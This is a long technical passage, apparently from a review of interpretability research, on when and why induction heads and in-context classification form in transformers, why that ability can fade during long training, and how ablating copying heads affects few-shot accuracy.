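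Training time and the amount of data are also hard to separate, because a language model sees mostly new text at every step. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated them by training small versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on fixed datasets of different sizes. Heads that connect grammatically related words appeared abruptly once the dataset was large enough.

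Catteau and colleagues also solved a simplified model with several heads, in which the heads picked up the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones only as the dataset grew. A sequence of stages like the one Edelman and colleagues saw could therefore arise partly because some patterns need more data than others, not only because of the path training takes. But Catteau and colleagues studied grammatical heads and an artificial retrieval task, so they have not shown this for induction circuits.

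The exact calculations in this section all concern attention layers learning artificial tasks, usually with simplified weights. Language models have many more layers and heads, and predicting natural text takes many skills at once. If the circuit builds up slowly before it becomes visible, as these theories suggest, its sudden appearance shouldn't need special training text at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests this in a language model and reports that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the induction scores jumped.

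The researchers then took the most influential samples from the window in which the heads emerged, steps 1,400 to 1,500, and replaced them with influential samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements promoted the heads more than random text did, whichever stage they came from. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window. These results make a trigger in the data unlikely. They can't show whether the model first needed enough training steps or enough text, because by step 1,400 it had had plenty of both.

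## What decides when the circuit forms, and whether it forms at all?

Induction heads form in some models after about 20 million tokens of training, and in others only after several billion. Much of this difference comes from how many tokens the model processes per weight update. Whether the heads form at all depends mainly on the training text, which has to repeat pairs of tokens often enough and reliably enough for copying to help.

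### Predicting the onset from the training settings

For each update of its weights, the model processes a batch of B sequences, each C tokens long. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with many combinations of batch size and context length, and fitted a formula for U, the number of updates before the best prefix-matching score starts to climb:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, B^0.37 is 2.8 and C^0.62 is 73.5, so U is about 2,800. The Pythia models trained on much larger batches:

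| | B = 16, C = 1,024 | B = 1,024, C = 2,048 (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| Updates before the onset | about 2,800 | about 390 |
| Tokens before the onset | 46 million | 0.8 billion |

Pythia needs a seventh of the updates but 18 times as many tokens. An update based on more text gives a better estimate of how the weights should change, but the improvement is less than proportional. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. (Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads in Pythia at around step 1,000, but they compared only eight checkpoints, and the formula gives the start of the climb.)

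Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens before the onset correlated at .986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers are updates multiplied by tokens per update, which is known in advance and varies about 4,000-fold. A harder test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

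Model size had no measurable effect, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a model ten times larger could need up to about a third more or fewer updates. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length, so the fit can't show whether changing either setting has the same effect in larger models.

The formula also seems to overstate the benefit of very large batches. When Aoyama and colleagues trained some configurations three times, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the average number of updates before the circuit formed from about 970 to 810, a drop of 16% rather than the predicted 40%. Forming the circuit after fewer updates also doesn't guarantee a better model. With a fixed budget of a billion tokens, the final loss improved up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse, even though the circuit kept forming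 after fewer updates.

The formula leaves out other training settings that also matter. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all the models they trained themselves. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a related artificial task, replacing the Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent substantially delayed the sudden improvement.

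### Repetition has to be frequent and reliable

Copying helps only if a token that appears again tends to be followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues separate this into two quantities:

- **Frequency** is the share of positions whose token has already appeared in the context.
- **Reliability** is the share of those positions where the next token repeats an earlier continuation.

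In "a b c a b c d a b e", five of the ten tokens have appeared before, so the frequency is 50%. Three of those five are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence, so the reliability is 60%.

Very short contexts contain too little repetition for induction heads to form. In ordinary web text, over 95% of sequences of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair, and models trained on such sequences never formed induction heads. To separate repetition from length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the proportion of training sequences that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score climbed faster and reached a higher level, but it did not start climbing significantly earlier. When only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

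For finer control, they then generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, forcing the second half of each sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 1% to 90% and six reliabilities from 10% to 90%. A fitted curve describes the boundary at which the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

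| Frequency | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability needed | 89% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than frequency. In the fitted model, doubling the reliability has the same effect as raising the frequency about sixfold. The clearest evidence comes from two models whose training texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 90%, but not when the two figures were swapped. This is probably because, in the second text, a head that copied whenever a token reappeared would be wrong nine times out of ten.

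The boundary does not apply directly to natural text. In 64-token sequences from the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the frequency is about 17% and the reliability only 7%. At that frequency, the curve would require a reliability of about 30%, yet models trained on this text did form induction heads. Some of these heads may be weaker than the 0.5 that the curve marks. Repetition is also uneven in natural text, whereas the artificial text applied the same rates to every token. A surname or technical term may recur with nearly the same continuation throughout a passage, while "the" is followed by something different each time. A model can learn to copy from the reliable cases even if the average is low.

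The amount of repetition in the training data also depends on the corpus and the tokenizer. The Pile, a mixed collection of text that includes code, had a frequency of 34% and a reliability of 35% with the same length and tokenizer. Tokenizers with smaller vocabularies generally produce more repetition because they split more words into pieces, and those pieces appear together each time the word is repeated.

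### Does the language need structure as well?

Aoyama and colleagues next built nine artificial languages to test whether repetition is enough. They varied three properties:

- **Local dependency:** the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- **Categories:** tokens belong to groups whose members tend to have similar continuations, much as nouns do.
- **Token frequencies:** these are uniform, bell-shaped, or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, which resembles natural language, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

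They then forced different amounts of repetition on each language. With frequency and reliability both at 10%, no language produced induction heads. With both at 90%, every language with local dependency did. Other properties mattered only near the boundary between these outcomes. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, the only language that produced induction heads had local dependency, categories and Zipfian frequencies. One success among nine languages is weak evidence that categories and Zipfian frequencies help, but the copying measures based on logits and predictions gave the same result.

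It is less clear whether local dependency is necessary. Models trained on languages without it never reached a high prefix-matching score, even with 90% repetition, but they did well on the other measures of copying. They may have learned to copy with an attention pattern that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect. Forcing pairs to repeat also creates a dependency between tokens that the underlying language lacks.

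### Why longer contexts can speed up or delay the circuit

According to the formula, models with longer contexts form the circuit after fewer updates. Experiments on recall tasks found the opposite. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of paired tokens, followed by one of the first members, whose partner the model had to output. The number of updates before the model began to succeed was proportional to

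V^0.79 · P^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and P is the number of pairs in the list. Doubling the list made learning take almost five times as long. Muşat and colleagues derived a similar result, with time growing as the square of the number of pairs, in the simplified model described in the previous section.

Part of the conflict comes from the unit of time. These are averages over three training runs on web text with a batch of 16 sequences, alongside the repetition typical of that text:

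| Context length | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 17% | 7% |
| 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 32% | 9% |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46% | 14% |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 53% | 17% |

With longer contexts, the circuit starts to form after fewer updates but more tokens. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so each update on longer sequences trains it on more predictions. In the recall tasks, each list has only one answer to predict, regardless of the list's length.

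The other difference is that the recall tasks add distractors, the irrelevant tokens among which the head has to find the right one, without adding repetition. A longer stretch of natural text also has more distractors, but it has more repeated pairs, and they are more reliable, as the last two columns show. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the benefits of a longer context outweighed the added difficulty in most of their language models.

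This balance may change in longer contexts. From 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the number of updates fell by only about a tenth, although the formula predicts a third. With larger batches, very long contexts also seemed to delay the onset even when it is measured in updates. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits level off while the number of distractors keeps growing, but they did not test this explanation.

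In a recall task, Zucchet and colleagues found that models learned up to four times as fast when the relevant pair appeared several times in a list, because attention spread evenly across the list already gives a repeated item a larger share. Burstiness, the clustering of related items in classification data, may help for a similar reason. Asking about two particular tokens more often than the rest made learning up to twice as fast, even though the researchers measured success on lists without either kind of repetition.

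However, too much repetition led models to learn the wrong rule. If the relevant pair appears two or more times, a model can answer with the most frequent partner in the list without matching the token it was asked about. That works during training but fails on a list where every pair appears once.

### Changing which predictions count

These results suggest that the circuit forms because it improves predictions of repeated text. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* by changing how much each prediction counted in the loss while keeping the text the same. Their model had 3 million parameters and two attention-only layers with eight heads each.

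They first had to find the predictions that depend on the circuit. In a trained model, they made small random changes to each head's weights and measured how the loss on each token varied with the model's overall loss. This gave every token a profile of 16 numbers, one per head. The second-largest pattern of variation in the profiles mostly separated tokens that completed a repeated pair from other tokens. For example, it distinguished rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards. Calculating the profiles took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

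Wang and Murfet then trained new models in which the tokens most associated with copying had 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their usual weight in the loss, with four random seeds for each:

- **At zero weight,** induction heads almost entirely failed to form.
- **At normal weight,** models usually formed one induction head and sometimes two.
- **At double and quadruple weight,** induction heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. At quadruple weight, models often formed three.

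Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, as expected if they are useful mainly to the heads that read their output. When the weight was zero, the prompt still contained the repeated pairs, but predicting them did not reduce the training loss. Repetition in the prompt is therefore not enough for the circuit to form.

Zero weight may only have delayed the circuit, since training stopped at around 20,000 steps. But *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that the circuit had formed by step 17,500 in the original version of this model, so the delay would have to be at least about 2,500 steps. The intervention was also not perfectly selective. It changed how heads responded to numbers and parts of words, and every reweighted model ended with a higher loss on normally weighted text than the unmodified model, with the zero-weight model's loss the highest.

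### Transplanting the circuit

Experimenters can also give a new model a circuit that has already formed in another model. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, took a model with 127 million parameters that had been trained on 100 million words of English. They discarded its tokenizer and the weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, kept everything in between, and continued training on different English text.

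The comparison was with a baseline model that started from random weights. After 30 million words, the baseline had a perplexity of 88.4 and the donor 70.9. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) To find out which parts were responsible, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted some of the donor's weights into an otherwise random model. They also did the reverse, replacing parts of the donor with random weights. Each figure is the share of the donor's gain that the resulting model achieved:

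| Parts | Transplanted into a random model | Randomized in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads alone | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads alone | −12% | 97% |

The circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. The random heads, which came from the same layers of the same donor, control for the possibility that any trained weights make a better starting point than untrained ones. Adding the random heads to the first layer raised the gain by 23 percentage points, while adding the circuit heads raised it by 65, so most of the benefit depends on what the circuit does.

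The circuit heads do little without the first layer because the previous-token heads depend on it. This model represents position by rotating each head's queries and keys through angles that grow with position. If the query and key vectors are the same at every position before rotation, the attention score depends only on the distance between two positions, and a head can learn to attend most strongly at a distance of one. The small network in the first layer supplies such a constant vector. When Fittschen and colleagues deleted that network's output, the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant part, the attention was 1.00.

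The transplanted weights could still have carried some knowledge of English. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand. They started from random weights and added the necessary structure, guided by measurements of the donor but without copying any of its weights. Before any training, the four hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, recovering 102% of the donor's gain. The extra 2% is within the variation between runs. The experiment measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether an early circuit also makes few-shot ability appear earlier.

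Donors also largely determined where the circuit formed. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialized layers three times, changing the token vectors, tokenizer and data order, and no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. When they started from the English donor instead, the induction heads were in nearly the same places each time. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found similar inheritance within a single training run, where most of the grown model's strongest induction heads came from copies of early ones.

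The advantage of having a circuit early shrinks once the baseline forms its own. In one set of runs, the English donor's perplexity was about 30% lower than the baseline's while only the donor had induction heads. Most of that lead disappeared as the baseline's heads formed, between about 15 and 30 million words, and by 100 million words it was about 4%. For this batch size and context length, the formula at the start of this section gives an onset of about 27 million words, which is in the right range but somewhat late, as is reasonable for a different architecture and tokenizer.

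Some early advantages don't depend on the circuit. Another donor was trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial bracket language in which every opening bracket must be closed but pairs of different types may cross. This donor had no induction circuit, and the recipient model formed induction heads no earlier than the baseline. The recipient's lead was smaller at first, peaking at about 15% before any of the models had induction heads, but it lasted longer. After 300 million words, perplexity was 32.2 with the bracket donor, 32.9 with the English donor and 33.2 for the baseline.

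## How do small transformers learn to classify from examples, and why can the ability fade?

Most studies of this question build on the character-labelling task that Chan and colleagues used to separate in-context from in-weights learning. Each prompt contains eight labelled drawings followed by a query, a drawing the model has to label. The drawings come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Later studies often replace the drawings with random points that form clusters.

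A shortened training prompt might look like this, with letters standing for drawings of different characters:

```
X 23   Y 24   X 23   Y 24   Z 7   X
```

Because X keeps its label throughout training, the model can answer "23" either by copying the label from the earlier drawings of X or by recalling it from its weights, and training rewards both equally. The in-context test uses new characters with arbitrary labels, and the in-weights test uses familiar characters that are missing from the examples. Some later studies also swap the labels of familiar characters, so a model gives the swapped label only if it follows the prompt.

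### Training data that favours the prompt

Chan and colleagues trained models on a mix of two kinds of prompt. "Bursty" prompts contained the query's character three times, and a second character three times so that the model couldn't just output the most common label. In the other prompts, all the characters were random, so the query's character appeared among the examples in only about one prompt in 200, and the model usually had to rely on labels stored in its weights. As the share of bursty prompts increased, models did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test.

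The researchers then kept 90% of the prompts bursty and changed other properties of the data:

- **More characters.** Going from 100 characters to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each character appears less often when there are more of them, but that isn't the whole reason. Even after the same number of appearances per character, the model with 1,600 characters had stored fewer labels.
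- **Less stable labels.** In some runs each character had several possible labels, one of which applied throughout a given prompt. This makes a stored label less reliable, and in-context learning improved.
- **More variation within a character.** Models relied on the prompt more when they saw 20 different drawings of each character than when they always saw the same one. This surprised Chan and colleagues, because variation also makes it harder to match the query to an example. It apparently made storing the labels harder still.

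In-context learning needed both bursty prompts and many characters. But in all these experiments, models that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other, whereas language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the character at rank x appears with a probability proportional to

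1 / x^a

If the exponent a is 0, all characters are equally common. If a is 1 and there are 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29% of appearances, while the character at rank 5,000 accounts for about one in 50,000. At this exponent, the model memorized the labels of the ten most common characters and used the prompt to label new ones, but it never learned the labels of the rare characters. With a larger a, in-context learning disappeared, probably because rare characters no longer contributed much to the loss. English word frequencies also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues noted that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

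The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even with the same number of layers and parameters as the transformers. They also did worse than them on the in-weights test, so they were not simply relying on stored labels instead.

### Why accuracy jumps

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the main effects of the data in a much smaller network. It had two single-head attention layers, followed by a small network that chose the label. The items were points from clusters, with 32 possible labels and usually eight examples in a prompt.

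In-context accuracy rose in two stages. The network first learned to pick one of the eight labels in the prompt at random, which raised its accuracy slowly from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% as the two parts of an induction circuit formed. The first layer began to attend from each label to the item before it, and the second layer began to attend from the query to the correct label.

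To check that the circuit was responsible, Reddy replaced both attention layers with a model that had only two adjustable numbers, one for how strongly each label attends to the item before it and one for how strongly the query attends to a label whose record matches. The reduced model still made the jump, and it responded to burstiness, the number of classes, variation and Zipfian frequencies in the same way as the full network.

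Reddy then wrote down a formula for the loss. Let α be the strength of the previous-token attention, β the strength of the matching, and γ how well the final network turns the label it receives into a prediction. With N examples in the prompt and L possible labels,

y = β · e^α / (e^α + N)

loss = ln[1 + (N − 1) · e^(−γ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)) + (L − N) · e^(−γe^y/(e^y + 2N))]

The second term inside the brackets comes from the wrong labels in the prompt, and the third from labels that are not in the prompt. At the start, α, β and γ are all 0 and the loss is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. As γ grows, the third term shrinks and the loss falls towards ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which is the loss from picking at random among the eight labels in the prompt.

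The second term can't shrink until y rises above 0, however large γ is. Even then, the early gains are small. With eight examples, the fraction (e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N) is only 0.09 when y is 1, but 0.53 when y is 3 and 0.90 when y is 5. y also depends on α, since at first only a ninth of a label's attention goes to the right item. As in the other accounts of the copying circuit, the parts multiply each other's effects. A larger γ increases the gain from better matching, until α and β grow quickly and the loss drops.

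This predicts that the easy first stage helps the circuit form. Reddy tested the prediction by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every prompt, so that picking a random label from the prompt was no better than guessing among all the labels. Only two of six runs then learned to classify from the examples. The other four improved slowly and got stuck.

Edelman and colleagues found the opposite with Markov chains, where learning to count single symbols delayed the induction circuit. The results may differ because picking a label from the prompt trains a part that the circuit needs.

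### Copying with fuzzy matching

In all these experiments, the correct label is in the prompt whenever in-context learning can succeed. The network has to find the right example and copy the label that follows it, as an induction circuit does with repeated text. The only added difficulty is that the query may be a different drawing of the same character, so the match is approximate. The network learns during training which drawings count as similar, but has to get each character's label from the prompt. These results therefore can't show how a model handles tasks whose answer is absent from the prompt.

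Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, studied approximate matching without any characters or labels. Each prompt is a list of random vectors e(1), …, e(T), followed by a query that resembles one of them, at a hidden position t:

query = C · e(t) + noise

target = W · e(t + 1) + noise

The matrix C sets how similar the query is to its match. In the main experiments, each number in the query had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8 with the corresponding number in e(t). The vectors are new in every prompt, so the model can't store any pairs. It has to find the vector in the list closest to the query and output a fixed transformation of the vector that follows it.

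Transformers with 2 to 32 layers learned to classify from examples, and previous-token and induction heads formed just as the loss dropped. One-layer transformers failed. Several kinds of network without attention also failed, even with 30 times as many training steps, which is consistent with the failure of recurrent networks on Omniglot.

Gonon and colleagues then took a two-layer transformer trained on random vectors, replaced its input and output weights, and trained only those new weights on Omniglot. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained on Omniglot from scratch needed. A matching circuit formed on random vectors therefore works for images too, although part of the saving may come from having fewer weights to adjust.

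The Omniglot task in this experiment was easier than the usual one because each prompt had only two examples and the query was an exact copy of one of them. The model had learned approximate matching on random vectors, but the transfer test didn't require it to match different drawings of the same character.

### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues had stopped most of their training runs at 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, even though every training prompt was bursty and copying from the prompt could always solve the task. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the decline in in-context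 accuracy.

The model was not memorizing whole prompts. It saw at most 1.6 billion of about 10²⁷ possible training prompts. But those prompts reused the same 32,000 drawings, so it had many chances to learn their labels.

Singh and colleagues tried many changes to the model and the data:

| Change | Effect on in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Longer running vector | Higher peak, slower decline |
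| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher peak, steeper decline |
| Zipfian frequencies with exponent 1 | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Zipfian frequencies with exponent 2 | Never appeared |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline in the time tested |

The penalty worked best, but models trained with it learned little in their weights, so they could not classify both from examples and from stored knowledge. When the penalty was too strong, the ability to classify from examples faded again.

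The length of the running vector may matter because in-context and in-weights learning compete for space in it. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models on data that allowed only one kind of learning. A longer vector consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. A longer vector therefore seems to preserve in-context learning by reducing the competition, not by making in-context learning easier.

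They also replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models, grouping related tokens such as "flag", "FLAG" and "Flag" into classes. In-context learning was weaker and faded sooner, and with one set of random starting weights it never appeared. The prompts were still artificial lists of items and labels.

Reddy saw no fading in the two-layer network and suggested that larger networks might slowly memorize the training data. But a later study found fading in a model with only two attention layers, so network size can't be the whole explanation.

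### A hybrid strategy takes over

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used 12,800 characters and prompts with two examples, one of which always showed the same character as the query. The study found that after in-context learning faded, the model used its weights to recognize the query's usual label but could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt, so this was not ordinary in-weights learning.

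Different prompts separate the possible strategies. Suppose the training labels are 23 for X and 24 for Y, and that V and W are two other characters:

| Prompt | Copying from the matching item | Hybrid strategy | Stored label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 23, Y 24, X | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | guess | 23 |
| X 24, Y 23, X | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| V 23, W 7, X | guess | 23 | 23 |
| V 5, W 7, X | guess | guess | 23 |

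Early in training, the model answered "24" on prompts like the third, so it was copying from the matching item. By the end of training, it answered "23". It also chose the right label in 98.7% of prompts like the fourth, where the label appears next to the wrong character. It rarely did better than chance on prompts like the last.

Both strategies need a head that attends to a label and copies it, and the same second-layer heads did this throughout. In the first layer, however, attention changed. While the model was copying from the matching item, first-layer heads attended from each label to the character before it, so the second layer could compare the query with that character. Later, they attended from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert a label into a representation of the character that usually has it, which the second layer compares with the query.

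Swapping layers between checkpoints supports this account. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost exactly as they had originally, except at the very start of training. When they fixed the first layer at a checkpoint and let the second layer keep developing, the models' behaviour stopped changing.

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. Singh and colleagues trained a model on prompts with random labels, where only copying from the matching item works, and it spent a long time on a plateau. They then used clamping, as in their earlier experiments on the copying circuit, to supply the second layer and output weights from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. With these in place, copying emerged quickly. In-context learning therefore appeared sooner when another strategy also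 worked.

The supplied second layer worked even when it came from a model trained solely on prompts like "V 23, W 7, X", where matching items never help, so its usefulness did not depend on its model having once copied from matching items. But it worked only if it came from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million training prompts. Earlier second layers had not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized. Once a model had fully learned the hybrid strategy, further training on ordinary bursty prompts did not bring in-context learning back. The two strategies help each other through the second layer but compete for the first layer.

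Singh and colleagues summarized this in a small mathematical model, which they trained like a network. Its loss has the form

(E_copy + μ) · E_hybrid + c · (overlap)

E_copy and E_hybrid measure how far each strategy is from complete. The strategies share two of their three parts, and each has one part of its own. The overlap term penalizes having both of these separate parts, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The hybrid's separate part is larger, so it takes longer to learn. If μ is above 0, only completing the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, so copying appears first and the hybrid then replaces it. If μ is 0, the completed strategies are equally good, and copying stays because it was learned faster.

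In a real model, copying may be slightly worse than the hybrid because it compares the query with one particular drawing, which may look quite different, while the hybrid compares it with something that stays the same for each label. If so, copying should last when the example and the query are the same drawing. When Singh and colleagues trained models on such prompts, in-context learning did persist, and it showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model. Differences between drawings may also explain why the earlier models reached a higher peak but declined more steeply when trained on more drawings of each character. The variation makes labels harder to store at first, but it also leaves copying at a lasting disadvantage.

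### When stored knowledge wins

Bryan Chan and colleagues give a more general account of the choice. Their idealized model contains an in-weights predictor g, which sees only the query, and an in-context predictor h, which combines the labels in the prompt:

prediction = w · g + (1 − w) · h

The weight w can differ for each prompt. The best choice is to use whichever predictor has the lower expected error for that prompt, and gradual updates during training can provably approximate this choice.

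The in-weights predictor improves each time it sees an item. In one version, if an item has appeared n times, always with the same label, and there are C possible labels, the probability it gives that label is

(n + ½) / (n + C/2)

With ten possible labels, this is 10% before the item has appeared, 70% after ten appearances and 96% after 100.

The in-context predictor can be useful the first time an item appears, but irrelevant labels in the prompt limit its accuracy. Suppose the prompt has four relevant and four irrelevant examples, and the predictor can give a relevant example at most e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as an irrelevant one. The probability it gives the right label is then at most 7.4/8.4, or 88%. The in-weights predictor overtakes it after the item has appeared about 33 times.

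Zipfian data can produce both in-context learning and stored labels. The model soon sees common items often enough for stored labels to become more reliable than the prompt, but the prompt remains the better guide to rare ones. One kind of fading occurs because even rare items eventually become familiar in a long training run. In small transformers, Bryan Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made it last longer. It didn't fade at all when they added enough noise to the items to keep stored labels unreliable.

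In these experiments, a tenth of the training prompts had no relevant example, so the model needed stored labels for those prompts. The theory does not fully explain the fading that Singh and colleagues saw in 2023, when every prompt contained a relevant example and either strategy could succeed. Bryan Chan and colleagues did not resolve that case. The disadvantage of matching one drawing to another, which the 2025 study identified, may partly explain the fading.

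### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a similar choice in a two-layer transformer trained only on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with ten symbols. The model could predict the next symbol by counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, or by recognizing which of the K chains it was reading and using that chain's stored probabilities. Recognition needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it fails on new chains, where counting still works.

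The number of training chains determined the outcome:

| Training chains | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorized the chains and never generalized |
| From about 94 to an estimated 7,000 | It generalized first, then switched to memorizing |
| More than an estimated 7,000 | It should keep generalizing indefinitely |

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between memorizing the chains and counting transitions. The circuit that counts transitions is the averaging induction circuit that Edelman and colleagues found. It took about the same time to form however many chains there were, while memorizing took longer with more chains. Whichever circuit starts to predict well first receives more of the later weight updates, so a small lead can decide the result. In 64 runs with 94 chains that differed only in their random starting weights, some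 formed the induction circuit early and the rest never formed it during the experiment.

If the threshold depends on which circuit the model learns faster, changing the learning speed of either one should move it. When the researchers slowed the learning of previous-symbol attention, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the model which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. Neither change made the induction circuit less accurate once it had formed, so these results are good evidence that learning speed sets the lower threshold.

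The upper threshold seems to depend on the model's capacity instead. Above it, the model can't store enough chains for memorizing to beat counting. The estimate of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the switch takes longer and longer as the number of chains, K, approaches the threshold. The time was roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², so a model with 6,300 chains would take about 25 times as long to switch as one with 3,500. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that models had memorized, gave about 5,000. Both thresholds are specific to this small model and task.

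The memorizing circuit works differently from an induction circuit. The first layer combines each symbol with the one before it, and the second layer averages these pairs over the whole sequence. The resulting vector identifies the chain, and a small network uses it to retrieve that chain's stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took this vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain.

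The same mechanism can also generalize. The researchers trained transformers whose second layer could only average over the sequence, which rules out an induction circuit. With enough training chains and a long enough vector, these models still learned to predict new chains. So a transformer can learn a new pattern from its prompt without looking up earlier matches. But the vector needed about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of symbols, so this method is more demanding than an induction circuit even for a very simple task.

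### Does few-shot ability fade in language models?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case of fading in a large language model, and did not train one themselves. They pointed out that natural text has a large vocabulary and Zipfian frequencies, both of which delayed fading in their experiments. Developers also usually train language models with a penalty on large weights. But they often train small models for a very long time to get models that are cheaper to use, and the team warned that these models could lose in-context learning without anyone noticing.

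The training histories described earlier do not suggest a general decline in few-shot ability. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept rising even as some heads lost their high induction scores. Natural text should also help in-context learning last because, unlike the artificial data, it keeps introducing names and facts that the model has never seen. The model therefore can't always use stored answers instead of the prompt.

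Additional training on particular facts can make a language model rely less on its prompt. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, including one whose answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then put a different, invented city in the prompt before asking the question. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. Even when it followed the prompt, it gave the memorized city a higher probability than before. The experiment tested whether the model would use a stated fact that contradicted its training, so it does not show whether long training on ordinary text weakens the ability to learn a task from examples.

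## What happens to few-shot accuracy when copying heads are disabled?

In early tests, disabling a trained language model's copying heads, also called induction heads, sharply reduced its few-shot accuracy. Later experiments suggest that most of this drop comes from disabling heads that also carry a summary of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling only the other copying heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random.

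### Ways to disable a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts.

The choice between mean and zero ablation matters because later layers were trained with the head's usual output. Suppose one number in that output is 5.1 when the head has found a match and 4.9 when it hasn't. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes the information about the match. Zero ablation also removes that information, but it gives later layers a value that never occurred in training, which can cause other errors. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared versions of the two methods in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Both made the models less likely to predict the word that had followed the current word when it last appeared, but mean ablation had the weaker effect.

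Disabling any part of a model may do some harm, so experimenters also disable randomly chosen heads as a comparison, preferably from the same layers. Huang (2026) did this with the smallest version of GPT-2 in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, using prompts that list four words and then repeat the first three. Huang used half the prompts to find the five most important heads and the other half to measure their effect. Disabling one of the five lowered the log-probability of the missing fourth word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers.

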